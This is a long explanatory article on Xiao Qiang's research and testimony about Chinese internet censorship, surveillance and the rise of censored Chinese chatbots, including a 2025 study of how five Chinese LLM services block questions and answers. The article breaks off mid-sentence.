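# Xiao Qiang on artificial intelligence, censorship and state control in China

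## Xiao Qiang's work and his account of Chinese censorship and surveillance before chatbots

Xiao Qiang (萧强) is a research scientist at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder and editor-in-chief of China Digital Times. This bilingual website collects, translates and explains online material from and about China, including posts that Chinese censors have deleted. Xiao has studied the Chinese state's control of the internet for more than two decades, and since at least 2019 he has written and testified about what artificial intelligence (AI) adds to that control. He first focused on facial recognition cameras and databases that pool personal records, and later also addressed chatbots.

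Xiao trained as a physicist. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and in 1986 entered a doctoral programme in astrophysics at the University of Notre Dame, according to the biography printed with his *China's Role in Global Digital Repression* (2023). When Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, he left the programme and flew home. He spent two months there contacting people in hiding and handing donations to victims and their families, according to his *Testimony before the U.S.-Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2019). From 1991 to 2002 he was executive director of Human Rights in China, a New York group, and in autumn 2003 he launched China Digital Times, according to the Hoover Institution's *China's Model of Digital Authoritarianism* (2021). At Berkeley he directs the Counter-Power Lab, whose staff and students measure Chinese internet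 blocking and build tools to get round it.

### What China Digital Times collects, and who pays for it

Much of Xiao's first-hand knowledge comes from the website's archive. He reported in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) that by May of that year his team had gathered more than 2,700 leaked censorship instructions from government bodies. Officials give these orders to website managers and editors, often by word of mouth, and journalists leak them. The team had also found more than 2,500 terms that users could not search for on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Two years later Xiao counted 264 blocked phrases about the Tiananmen massacre alone. They included "May 35", a way of writing 4 June, and at times "today" and "that year".

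The team finds such terms by trial and error and with tips from users. This method can show that Weibo blocked a particular word or that an official issued a particular order, but not what share of all censorship the team has caught. It also favours subjects the team thinks to test.

The archive also serves Xiao's campaign against censorship. He told the commission that censorship and propaganda work best when internet users do not notice them, and that exposing them speeds the loss of trust in the government. He ended his statement by asking Congress to "significantly increase" its funds for internet freedom, including money for technology that opens access to the internet. His own lab was developing such technology.

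American public money has also supported the website, at least indirectly. The New York Times' *Cuts to U.S.-Backed Rights Groups Seen as a Win for China* (2025) lists China Digital Times among the grantees of the National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that Congress established in the 1980s and the US government largely funds. In February 2025 the endowment told several groups working on China that it had suspended their funding indefinitely. Beijing has long accused the endowment of stirring up protests. The funding is a reason to treat Xiao's policy advice as coming from an interested party. It matters less for the archive, since anyone can search the leaked documents he has published.

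### Three layers of control

Nearly everything Xiao later says about AI assumes a system with three layers: filtering at the border, deletion by companies inside the country, and organised propaganda. He described all three to the House Select Committee on the CCP in July 2024, at a hearing published as *The Great Firewall and the CPP's Export of Its Techno-Authoritarian Surveillance State* (2024).

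The border layer is the Great Firewall in the narrow sense, the equipment and institutions that filter traffic between China and the rest of the world. Xiao told the committee that its official name is the State Data Cross-Border Security Gateway. When a computer in China requests the address of a forbidden site, the system can return a false address, discard the traffic or break the connection. Xiao said tens of millions of people get past it with circumvention tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which send encrypted traffic through a server abroad. The operators respond with what he called active probing, in which the firewall contacts a suspicious server and blocks it if it responds as a circumvention tool would.

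Outsiders can measure this layer better than the other two. The Counter-Power Lab checked the world's 10,000 most visited websites and found 1,382 of them blocked, or about one in seven. A later and much broader project, GFWatch, had discovered more than 640,000 blocked domains since March 2020, according to Dirks (2024). The two projects tested different sets of sites, so the difference between their figures does not show how much blocking grew.

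The agency in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), regulates online content and reports to a party commission under Xi Jinping. In the transcript of the 2024 hearing, Xiao says the CAC has directly managed the firewall "since 2008", but the agency did not exist then. His 2017 statement dates the commission's forerunner, the party's leading group on cyberspace, to March 2014. He may have meant 2018, when the group became a commission. The transcript has at least one other wrong year, in a congressman's remark that Xi rose to power in 2001.

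Within China, the state makes companies do most of the deleting. Xiao's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how these duties grew. Rules from December 2012 required users to register under their real names and gave companies a larger role in removing and reporting posts. A September 2013 court ruling allowed up to three years in prison for a defamatory rumour that 500 people had reposted or 5,000 had viewed. When a company falls short, officials summon its managers for a talk, which can end in a fine or the loss of a licence. The authorities held 678 such talks in 2016 and 2,003 in 2017.

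Companies employ thousands of censors to meet these demands and often outsource the work to contractors. Xiao says one contractor, Beyondsoft, employs more than 8,000 workers for this purpose.

Xiao's best evidence on propaganda is a collection of propaganda officials' emails that an anonymous Twitter user leaked in 2015, including those of a Communist Youth League branch responsible for Shanghai's universities and a local internet office in Jiangxi province. The emails contain reports on the work of "internet commentators", people whom the government organises and often pays to post in its favour, and directories of their names. Xiao concludes from these documents that the state mobilised more than 10 million college students for what officials called "online public opinion struggle". However, the archives he describes come from local offices, so they are indirect evidence for a national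 total, and a student on a list may have posted daily or never. At the House Intelligence Committee's *China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2019) hearing, the chairman, Adam Schiff, gave a lower figure of "hundreds of thousands", but he was counting only paid commentators.

Specialists disagree about which layer of control matters most. Xiao thinks it is the firewall, because without it, material that companies delete at home would reach Chinese readers again from abroad. He told the House committee that the People's Republic would cease to exist without the firewall, "given enough time". Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that supports anti-censorship tools with money from Congress, testified alongside him and disagreed. Kretchun said control now depends less on blocking foreign sites than on domestic platforms such as WeChat, which are good enough that most users never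 try to leave. He cited a Stanford study in which researchers gave students in Beijing circumvention tools. Few used them to reach the global internet until the researchers offered an incentive, but the students who did reach it had a lasting interest in politically sensitive material.

The experiment counts against the idea that many people in China are eager to get past the firewall. It does not show what would happen if the firewall were removed, because the students' friends and the sites and apps they shared were all still behind it. Kretchun's view of everyday use is more persuasive because his organisation pays for circumvention tools, so he had little to gain from saying that tools alone no longer work.

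### Cameras, voices and pooled data

In 2017 Xiao was still fairly hopeful. In his statement to the commission that year, he wrote at length about the coded language Chinese users used to mock their rulers, such as "Zhao family" for the people who hold power, and did not discuss AI. He noted that livelier discussion of social causes had declined, but he called digital activism "a vital driver of change". Two years later he told the Senate that he, too, had once had "strong hope" that the internet would help make China a democracy.

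In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Xiao described surveillance technology that uses AI for recognition and sorting. A face-recognition system turns a photograph into a string of numbers and searches for the nearest match among those it has stored. Voice recognition does much the same with a recording of a phone call. Both improve with more examples, which is why Xiao thought China had an advantage. In *We Must Begin to Rethink the Assumptions That Have Guided US Policies* (2019), an exchange published by the Office of Senator Ted Cruz, he said the United States led in many areas of AI but not in putting face and voice recognition to use, because China had so much data to train on.

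A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, generates text rather than monitoring people. Its developers split a very large body of text into words and pieces of words, then train the model to predict each piece from those before it. After each round of predictions, software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct piece slightly more probable. A model trained this way can produce fluent text on almost any subject. The developers then use alignment training to teach it what to answer and what to refuse, giving it examples of good answers and rewarding the responses they prefer. In 2019 Xiao was concerned with surveillance, and the question of what a machine might write for people had not yet come up.

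Xiao assembled figures for each kind of data:

| Data | What Xiao reported in January 2019 |
|---|---|
| Video | 176 million cameras by 2017, with plans for 626 million by 2020 |
| Voice | 70,000 samples collected in Anhui province by 2015 |
| DNA | 54 million records, with a target of 100 million by 2020 |
| Social credit | 400 datasets from more than thirty government bodies by mid-2017 |

He took these numbers from Chinese state media, official documents and other researchers. He expected China to have 626 million surveillance cameras by 2020, which seems to have been too high, though the expansion was still enormous. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, China had over half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras, and a congressman at the 2024 hearing put the number at 500 million.

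Xiao's account of social credit, a government programme to record how people and firms behave, mixes what existed with what officials had planned. He wrote that poor scores had kept more than 11 million people from freely buying air tickets by mid-2018. But he names unpaid taxes, debts and traffic fines as the grounds for such limits, and a blacklist can handle those without AI.

Xiao worried that once officials could tie a face, a voice, a DNA sample and a credit record to one identity number, they could follow a person across all of them. China has no independent courts to stop them. This is usually called digital authoritarianism, which Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, whom Watson quotes in *Digital Authoritarianism*, define as the use of information technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations". Xiao used the term too,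 though by June 2019 he was warning the Senate of a "digital totalitarian state".

### Stopping opposition in advance

Xiao's boldest claim in these texts is that officials can use big data to anticipate protests and surges of public opinion, and so "act preemptively to quash opposition". He made it in the 2019 article without citing a source. The *Journal of Democracy* (2019) was more cautious on its news page, saying that the new technologies "may soon" make this possible. Xiao told the Senate that they "can" help the state to do it. By March 2023 he was describing it as existing practice, writing that government agencies use face recognition and data analysis to predict activity and take pre-emptive action against perceived threats. For this he cites a 2019 brief on "Safe Cities", a surveillance package that Huawei had by then installed in dozens of countries.

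Even if a program making this kind of prediction wrongly flagged only one harmless person in a thousand, it would raise 1.4 million false alarms in a population of 1.4 billion, and the few real organisers would be hard to pick out among them. Police who had to justify each arrest in court could do little with such a list, but a state that detains people without trial could still use it.

Xinjiang, the western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, comes closest to confirming Xiao's account. Schiff told the House Intelligence Committee about a police app there, documented by Human Rights Watch, that flagged "suspicious" behaviour using data as varied as the colour of a person's car, the files on a phone and gifts to religious organisations. Witnesses at the same hearing estimated that between one million and 1.5 million people were in internment camps. The authorities there pooled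 data and acted before anyone had protested. But detention on that scale looks more like the result of suspecting a whole people than of using software to pick out future dissidents.

In other cases, the system has missed people the authorities had strong reason to catch. Xiao presented two of the clearest examples to the House committee in 2024. Ruan Xiaohuan, a cybersecurity specialist, started an anonymous blog in 2009 that taught readers how to evade censorship, and he dared the party to catch him. Shanghai police arrested him twelve years later, in May 2021. In October 2022, Peng Lifa staged a protest on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. These cases don't show how often the system fails, because a protest that takes place is visible, while one that police prevented with a visit the night before may leave no trace.

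In February 2020, Xiao (2020) wrote in the *Taipei Times* that the COVID-19 outbreak showed Xi's dictatorship to be far from "perfect", because its obsession with controlling information had kept citizens from learning what was happening around them. He also expected the government to use the outbreak to justify more surveillance. Khalil, in *Digital Authoritarianism, China and COVID*, drew a different lesson, that the pandemic had proved to the party that surveillance on this scale was "feasible and effective". Both can be right, since censorship suppresses early warnings, but a government that already knows what it is looking for can still track a population closely. Predicting dissent is harder than censorship or tracking, because the police must guess at something that people have learned to hide.

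Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2019 that how governments use these systems depends on local politics, and that technology "does not magically enable governments to control society". She cited Ecuador, where a new government was investigating abuses of the surveillance system that its predecessor had installed with Chinese help. China has had no such change of government, so the example limits Xiao's claims about exports more than his claims about China. There is good evidence that surveillance in China helps the police find and punish a person they already want. Xiao's claim that it also lets them stop a protest before anyone has announced it was, in 2019, an inference from the amount of data they held.

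## From hope about ChatGPT to a warning to Congress, 2023 to 2024

When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Xiao hoped for a time that the chatbot would breach the Great Firewall. He recalled this in a July 2026 interview published by Radio Free Asia as *萧强：民主与专制新冷战开打 “AI柔术”思维对抗庞大国家机器* (2026). The free world had the most advanced language models, and he felt the optimism that the internet and Google had once inspired.

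By his account, the hope lasted less than two years. The CAC quickly wrote rules for the new technology, and Chinese companies applied some twenty years of censorship experience to training their own models. They took frameworks from open-source and American work and added their own methods of control, which satisfied the government. Xiao compared the result to Baidu, the Chinese search engine, which had also served both economic growth and political control.

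He was describing his feelings more than three years later, but the dates support his account of how fast the response was. The CAC published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared.

### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), with the agreement of six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

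Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires everyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids output that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, and output that harms the national image. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Companies must also prevent discrimination, including when they select training data, and respect intellectual property.

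Beijing explains the rules mostly in terms that other governments would recognise. An official question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security and bias. It also cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to develop general AI while guarding against its risks. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, gives fraud as an example of what could go wrong.

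The government also wanted an AI industry. The accounting firm PwC compared the final text with the April draft in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) and found that regulators had dropped the fines and the power to shut a service down permanently. Officials would normally ask a company to correct a fault first, and order a suspension if it refused or the violation was serious. This fits Xiao's comparison with Baidu.

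The political purpose is clearer in a draft national standard for the same kind of service, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The introduction to the translation describes the standard as mainly an effort to stop AI systems from producing content the party objects to, with examples ranging from pornography and copyright infringement to criticism of the party's monopoly on power. The stated reasons may be sincere, but the rules that protect people from fraud or abuse also protect the party from criticism, and companies must follow all of them.

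### "The Emperor Got AI"

Xiao voiced his disappointment on 23 July 2024, when he testified before the House Select Committee on the CCP. He spent most of his opening statement on the firewall, its export and two Chinese dissidents, and turned to AI at the end. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had already mentioned Xiao's habit of comparing periods of Chinese internet history to *Star Wars* films. The early years of free expression were *A New Hope* and the Xi era was *The Empire Strikes Back*. Xiao told the committee that the next episode was unfortunately not *Return of the Jedi* but "The Emperor Got AI".

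His main argument took one sentence. Because AI relies on the centralisation of massive data, he said, it "tends to empower centralized autocratic governments" over decentralised democracies. Written out, with a middle step that he left unsaid, the argument runs:

1. AI depends on large amounts of data gathered in one place.
2. A centralised state can gather data more freely than a democracy can.
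3. AI therefore strengthens autocracies against democracies.

AI does depend on data, but different kinds of AI need different data. A government that pools identity records gets better face recognition. A language model trains mainly on text, much of it from public websites that a company in any country can copy. Camera footage and bank records do little to improve its writing.

Data is also only one of the things a country needs for AI. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, listed data alongside engineers, electricity, popular applications and powerful computers, and put the most weight on computers (FDD, 2026). The think tank had a reason to stress computers because it was arguing against selling American chips to China, but every large model needs them.

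The claim that the Chinese state can gather data freely has better support. Xiao gave the committee two examples besides the cameras and police databases he had described in 2019. The digital yuan, a currency issued by the central bank, could let the state track every payment a person makes, though he conceded that the trials had not reached the scale the government wanted. The state also supplies VPNs to large numbers of users. They can search X, formerly Twitter, but cannot open Voice of America, and the authorities can monitor their traffic.

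It is less certain that officials can combine all this. The opening remarks in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026) describe Beijing as still "working to integrate" its data into a unified framework. Democracies have large collections of data too. American technology companies hold the records of billions of people, and the main difference is that courts and legislatures can limit what the government takes from those companies.

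The conclusion that AI favours autocracies is the weakest part of the argument, at least as a forecast of which countries will lead. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that China is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. If central control of data were decisive, China could lead despite these weaknesses.

FDD gave China more credit, citing great strides in most of the areas on its list. Xiao told the committee in 2024 that China's technology sector was second to that of the United States.

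A shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese companies from competing in AI, however. Lohn (2026) told the US-China commission that they had overtaken American companies in open models, and that even major US companies now use Chinese ones. Police also need far less computing power to match faces than a company needs to train a leading language model. Xiao had said that AI consolidates the party's power at home and weakens democratic competitors abroad. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, and that claim would hold even if China never led the world in AI.

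By 2026 he had shifted his emphasis to how AI concentrates resources in general. In the Radio Free Asia interview, he said it empowers large companies as well as the regime. This argument is easier to defend because it covers chips and money too, but it no longer implies that autocracies have a special advantage, since a rich democracy can also concentrate resources.

### What a model learns about patriotism

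Andy Kim, a Democrat on the committee, asked Xiao to say more about AI and the party's control. Xiao gave the example of asking a chatbot what patriotism is. He said ChatGPT distinguishes love of one's country from love of its government, state or culture, while a Chinese model trained on propaganda treats them as the same, so that loving China means loving the Communist Party, Chinese culture and the Chinese people.

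If nearly all of a model's training texts about loving the country also praise the party, its answers will do the same, even if no one writes a rule. Xiao also mentioned supervised training, a form of alignment training, and censors who monitor the results. Any of these could produce an answer that merges country and party, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which one did.

Patriotism is a good example because the question sounds harmless. A fluent reply gives the user no sign that anything is missing, whereas a refusal to answer a question about the Tiananmen massacre at least shows that the subject is forbidden. But Xiao did not name a Chinese model or read out any actual answers, so his example shows how the merging could happen but not how often it does.

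Kretchun, of the Open Technology Fund, said that when censors delete a fact from the web, it also disappears from the text used to train future models. He called these gaps "memory holes". A company can retrain a model to answer questions it was taught to refuse, but the model still can't supply facts that were missing from its training data.

Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, the third witness, said Chinese-language sites made up 1.3% of the world's websites, down from 4.3% about a decade earlier. Krishnamoorthi added that the number of Chinese website domains had fallen from roughly 51 million in 2019 to about 32 million in 2023.

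These figures are counts of sites, and a site can hold one page or a million. Some of the writing has probably moved into apps such as WeChat, where outsiders cannot easily collect it, and some survives abroad in archives like China Digital Times. A foreign developer could train a model on such an archive, but a Chinese company that has to satisfy the CAC has strong reason to leave it out. In his argument about data, Xiao overlooks one way that censorship hurts the state. As its censors delete more, its own companies have less Chinese text to train on.

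### Decentralised tools

Asked at the hearing how the United States could help people who speak out, Xiao called for a much larger budget for technology to counter the firewall, naming "decentralized generative AI tools". He described them as another threat to the party's control of ideology and online content. It is hard to see why decentralised tools would worry the party if, as he mainly argued, AI by its nature favours whoever centralises.

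Distinguishing between training a model and using it reconciles the two claims. Training a large model takes a lot of data and computing power, usually under one organisation's control. Running a finished model takes much less. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to their own machine, and its maker then can't withdraw that copy or see what people ask it. AI can therefore concentrate power while companies are building it but spread power once they release it. Xiao did not draw this distinction at the hearing, and without it his sentence about centralised governments is too sweeping.

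Someone still has to pay for the training and decide what the model will say. In 2024 Xiao complained that the good tools belonged to big American companies, while Chinese companies had to censor theirs. Two years later the supply of open models had grown, but much of it came from China. According to Lohn, American AI companies block access to their services from China, and the Great Firewall blocks those services too. He also said US companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers, without sending sensitive data to an outside firm. A dissident in Shanghai would value the same privacy, but would get it from a model whose developer answers to the CAC.

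### Would the state outlast the firewall?

Xiao assumed that people would use an uncensored tool. He told the committee that censored Chinese models would not meet the population's demand if there were an alternative. On the same assumption, he predicted that the People's Republic would not outlast the firewall. He compared the firewall to the Berlin Wall and said that people would walk across to freedom if it were removed. He argued that the party cannot say who elected it or whom it represents, and that it would lose its legitimacy if people could debate those questions openly.

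The experiment that Kretchun cited is the best test of this belief so far. The economists Yuyu Chen of Peking University and David Yang, then at Stanford, describe it in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018). In November 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools and randomly assigned the other 1,476. Two-thirds of this group received 18 months of free access to one of the best tools on the market, worth $25 a month.

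Chen and Yang also chose two-thirds of the students, again at random, and spent four months encouraging them to read foreign news. They sent these students newsletters about blocked websites for the first two months, then gave them four quizzes over the next two. On each quiz, students earned $2.50 for correct answers, which they could find through the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The researchers could see which foreign sites students visited through the tool. Of the original recruits, 1,372 completed the last survey in April 2017.

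Free access alone had little effect. Only 53% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, and fewer than 5% of its active users regularly read foreign news. The newsletters also made little difference to students' reading, but the paid quizzes raised encouraged students' average reading of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, encouraged students who had activated the tool still read the newspaper for 4.4 minutes a week more than those who had received only the tool. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

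Fear does not seem to explain the low interest, since most of the students used the tool to look at pornography at least once, although they knew it logged their activity. Loyalty is not a good explanation either. In the first survey, 68.9% said they did not completely trust the central government. A second method, which hid individual answers, gave 69.7%, so few students seem to have been concealing their views.

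Students who did read foreign news changed their minds. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, exposed students reported 21.3% lower trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also passed on some of what they learned. When an active reader knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

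Chen and Yang then used these results to simulate giving the tool to many more students. If students received only the tool, too few would read foreign news for it to spread, and censorship would hold. If every student also received the encouragement, enough would read it to inform the whole student population. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, still concludes that censorship may survive even if many citizens gain access.

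This counts heavily against the comparison with Berlin. East Berliners knew what was on the other side, while most of these students had a free way through the firewall and did not use it to read the news. Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), "We need to tell people where to look." Xiao is right that uncensored information changes what people think of the party, but he is too confident that they will seek it out. Students who think less of their government may also leave the country instead of opposing it. His prediction also allowed for "enough time" and set no date by which it could be proved wrong.

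The experiment suggests a better case for decentralised AI than the one Xiao made. The students rarely visited foreign newspapers unprompted, but people use chatbots for homework, for work and out of curiosity. An uncensored chatbot could give them fuller answers to questions they were already asking. This is a guess, because no one in the experiment used one.

### What he asked Congress to do

Xiao included six recommendations in his written statement. Four of them came up at the hearing:

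- **Investment:** sanction, or block investment in, Chinese companies that play a crucial role in large-scale censorship, surveillance and manipulation.
- **Individuals:** sanction people who play a significant role in developing such technology. His example was Fang Binxing, known in China as the father of the Great Firewall.
- **Institutions:** blacklist the universities and research institutes involved.
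- **New tools:** support circumvention technology and decentralised AI with resources, research and opportunities to collaborate.

He also asked members of Congress to nominate the blogger Ruan Xiaohuan and the Sitong Bridge protester Peng Lifa for the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize.

Xiao was more careful about investment than some of the people questioning him. When Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican who wanted to stop all American investment in China, asked for his view, Xiao said that the global economy was not his field and limited his answer to companies with a crucial role in digital control. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him setting a similar limit for individuals, who would need to have played "a significant role". The blacklist of institutions is harder to keep narrow, because a university laboratory's paper on improving face recognition may help both the police and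 the makers of phone locks. Xiao did not tell the committee how he would decide such cases.

His own testimony raises doubt about funding new tools. He said, in effect, that getting through the firewall doesn't require especially advanced technology, since Chinese developers already make many working open-source tools. The difficulty is getting them to ordinary users while the authorities suppress every channel and Apple removes VPN apps from its Chinese store. A decentralised AI model would face the same obstacle. Kretchun (2024) addressed this more directly in his *Written Statement*, calling on Apple, Google and other American companies to stop helping with Chinese censorship. But when a congressman asked at the hearing whether anyone had found a way to spread such tools from user to user inside China, Kretchun said that no one had managed it at scale.

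## Language models as censors and as censored speakers, 2025

By 2025 Chinese companies were using language models to censor what people post online, and they were also censoring what their own chatbots write. That year Xiao commented on a leaked dataset apparently built to train an automated censor, and he and three University of Michigan researchers tested how five Chinese chatbots block questions and answers.

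### Judging other people's posts

TechCrunch, an American technology news site, reported the leak on 26 March 2025 under the title "Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine". The data came from an unsecured server, according to AINews' *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship*. It totalled about 300 gigabytes and included 133,000 pieces of content, along with instructions telling a language model how to classify and rank such material. Global Voices, a citizen-media site, describes 38 categories, some as ordinary as culture and sports. Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, lists corruption, labour disputes, Taiwan politics and political satire among the sensitive subjects. The exact origin of the data is unknown.

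Xiao contrasted the system with older censorship, which he said relied on human labour for keyword filtering and manual review. He said a model trained on such instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity of state-led ...".

Satire is a good test of what he meant by granularity. Suppose a user posts an invented story about a restaurant manager who rewrites the house rules so that he never has to retire. Many Chinese readers would think of Xi Jinping, whose government abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, but the story contains nothing that matches a keyword list. A censor using a language model can give it the post and an instruction in ordinary words, such as to flag stories that mock current leaders. The model generates a label the same way it generates any other text. Its training text probably included political fables and arguments about term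 limits, so "flag" may be the most probable label even though the post names nobody. The same model might also flag a real complaint about a restaurant manager.

Xiao's contrast leaves out a stage. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted machine learning, sentiment analysis and image recognition as the volume of posts outgrew their human reviewers. These conventional programs need many labelled examples of each category before they work, whereas a censor using a language model can describe a new category in a sentence and start at once. Language models therefore add more to the granularity of censorship than to its efficiency, since other software was already handling much of the volume.

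The leak does not show whether anyone used the system or how accurate it was. Accuracy matters because sensitive posts are rare. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 100 million posts in a day, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are sensitive. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95,000 sensitive posts and 999,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged posts would be harmless.

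A platform that deleted every flagged post would anger many innocent users. If people checked the flags first, each reviewing an assumed 1,000 posts a day, the platform would need about 1,100 reviewers, compared with 100,000 without the classifier. Even a classifier whose flags are usually wrong can therefore cut the reviewing work by about 99%, but the platform still has to employ people.

### Why companies still hire censors

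Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found this division of labour across the industry in *The party's AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). They conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship, while people supply the political judgement. Baidu sells two moderation products that run on its Ernie models. Baidu says that the software makes a first pass and sorts posts into queues, that human reviewers handle satire and coded speech, and that it uses their decisions to train the models further.

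Baidu's products provide better evidence than the leak does that Chinese companies use language models as censors, because Baidu sells them openly. How well they work is uncertain, since the description comes from Baidu itself. Baidu still leaves satire, one of the subjects in the leaked data, to people.

ASPI also examined about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers asked for "political acumen" and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840, which is less than the average salary in large Chinese cities. Many wanted reviewers to help improve the software by reporting how it handled different cases. Some wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. At these wages a company saves little by replacing a reviewer, which may be one reason the jobs survive. ASPI expects better technology to remove most of the remaining need for human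 reviewers.

The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the ASPI report, but the employers wrote the advertisements themselves. A report by Australia's ABC, carried by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025), describes a similar routine in which AI systems first scan every post, a step called machine review, and platforms also rely on hundreds of thousands of human moderators.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, attributes the shortcomings of automated censorship to what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, so platforms collect fewer open examples of dissent to train a classifier on. Censorship therefore leaves gaps in what the censor's own software can recognise, much as it leaves Kretchun's "memory holes" in chatbots. Posts from X could fill some of the gaps in the training data,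 but people on Western platforms write about politics differently. Law cites simulations in which the extra data did not make up for the bias.

This problem should affect a language model less because it needs fewer labelled examples, but it can still miss a new code word. Law therefore advises Chinese people writing on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the authorities collect fewer samples of coded language.

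Xiao's example of AI-era censorship shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell which technology a censor is using. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, which WeChat could have done with a keyword list alone.

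### Testing five chatbots

Meyer (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that DeepSeek's chatbot gave many people outside China "their first taste of Chinese censorship" when it became popular abroad in January 2025. In *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*, Brown objects to calling it a tool of censorship, because DeepSeek censors only itself. That fairly describes a model trained to decline questions, but not a service in which other software removes answers the model has written.

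Xiao helped to measure that second process, with Anna Ablove, Shreyas Chandrashekaran and Roya Ensafi. For their paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, they tested DeepSeek and four other chatbots. They presented the results in February 2026 at the NDSS Symposium, a computer security conference. The Open Technology Fund, Kretchun's organisation, supported the work with a fellowship. The researchers have published their data, so others can check the counts.

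The team worked with three specialists in Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger censorship. It prepared each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, the script common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each chatbot's website one character at a time, as a person would, and opened a new chat for every question. The team ran the full set five times, for 1,200 trials per service. It also decrypted the traffic between its own browser and each company's server to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

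The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Total, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

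All five companies are subject to the Interim Measures, yet Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance. The rules evidently leave companies considerable discretion in how they comply. Because the team chose its questions to provoke censorship, the totals are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user has a question blocked.

The researchers also worked from outside mainland China. They ran the main tests from the United States, after smaller checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan that February. Blocking worked the same way in all four places, but users in mainland China might have seen something different.

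### Blocking the question

Input blocking happens before the service searches the web or begins an answer. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it almost always did so in all five runs. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both Chinese scripts. Xiao had reported "May 35th" among the terms that Weibo blocked years earlier.

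Every question blocked at input contained a word or combination of words that was enough on its own to trigger the filter. The companies seem to have put something close to an old keyword filter in front of their new models. They still relied on what Xiao and his co-authors call "traditional, dated blocking strategies" in the same month that he spoke of language models improving on keyword lists.

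A keyword filter gives the same result every time, while a language model may refuse a question one day and answer it the next. A national standard from 2025, which Ryan and colleagues describe, requires companies to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. For a company facing such tests, a crude filter is safer than a subtler model that sometimes makes mistakes.

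### Blocking the answer

Output blocking is harder, because the software has to check a text that the model is still writing. Qwen's response to "Who is the leader of China?" shows what happens:

1. The question passed the input filter, and the model began to write.
2. Alibaba's server sent the answer to the browser in small pieces. It named Xi Jinping as China's leader and president and mentioned the influence he has through his position in the party.
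3. The server then sent an error code to report that the output had failed an inspection.
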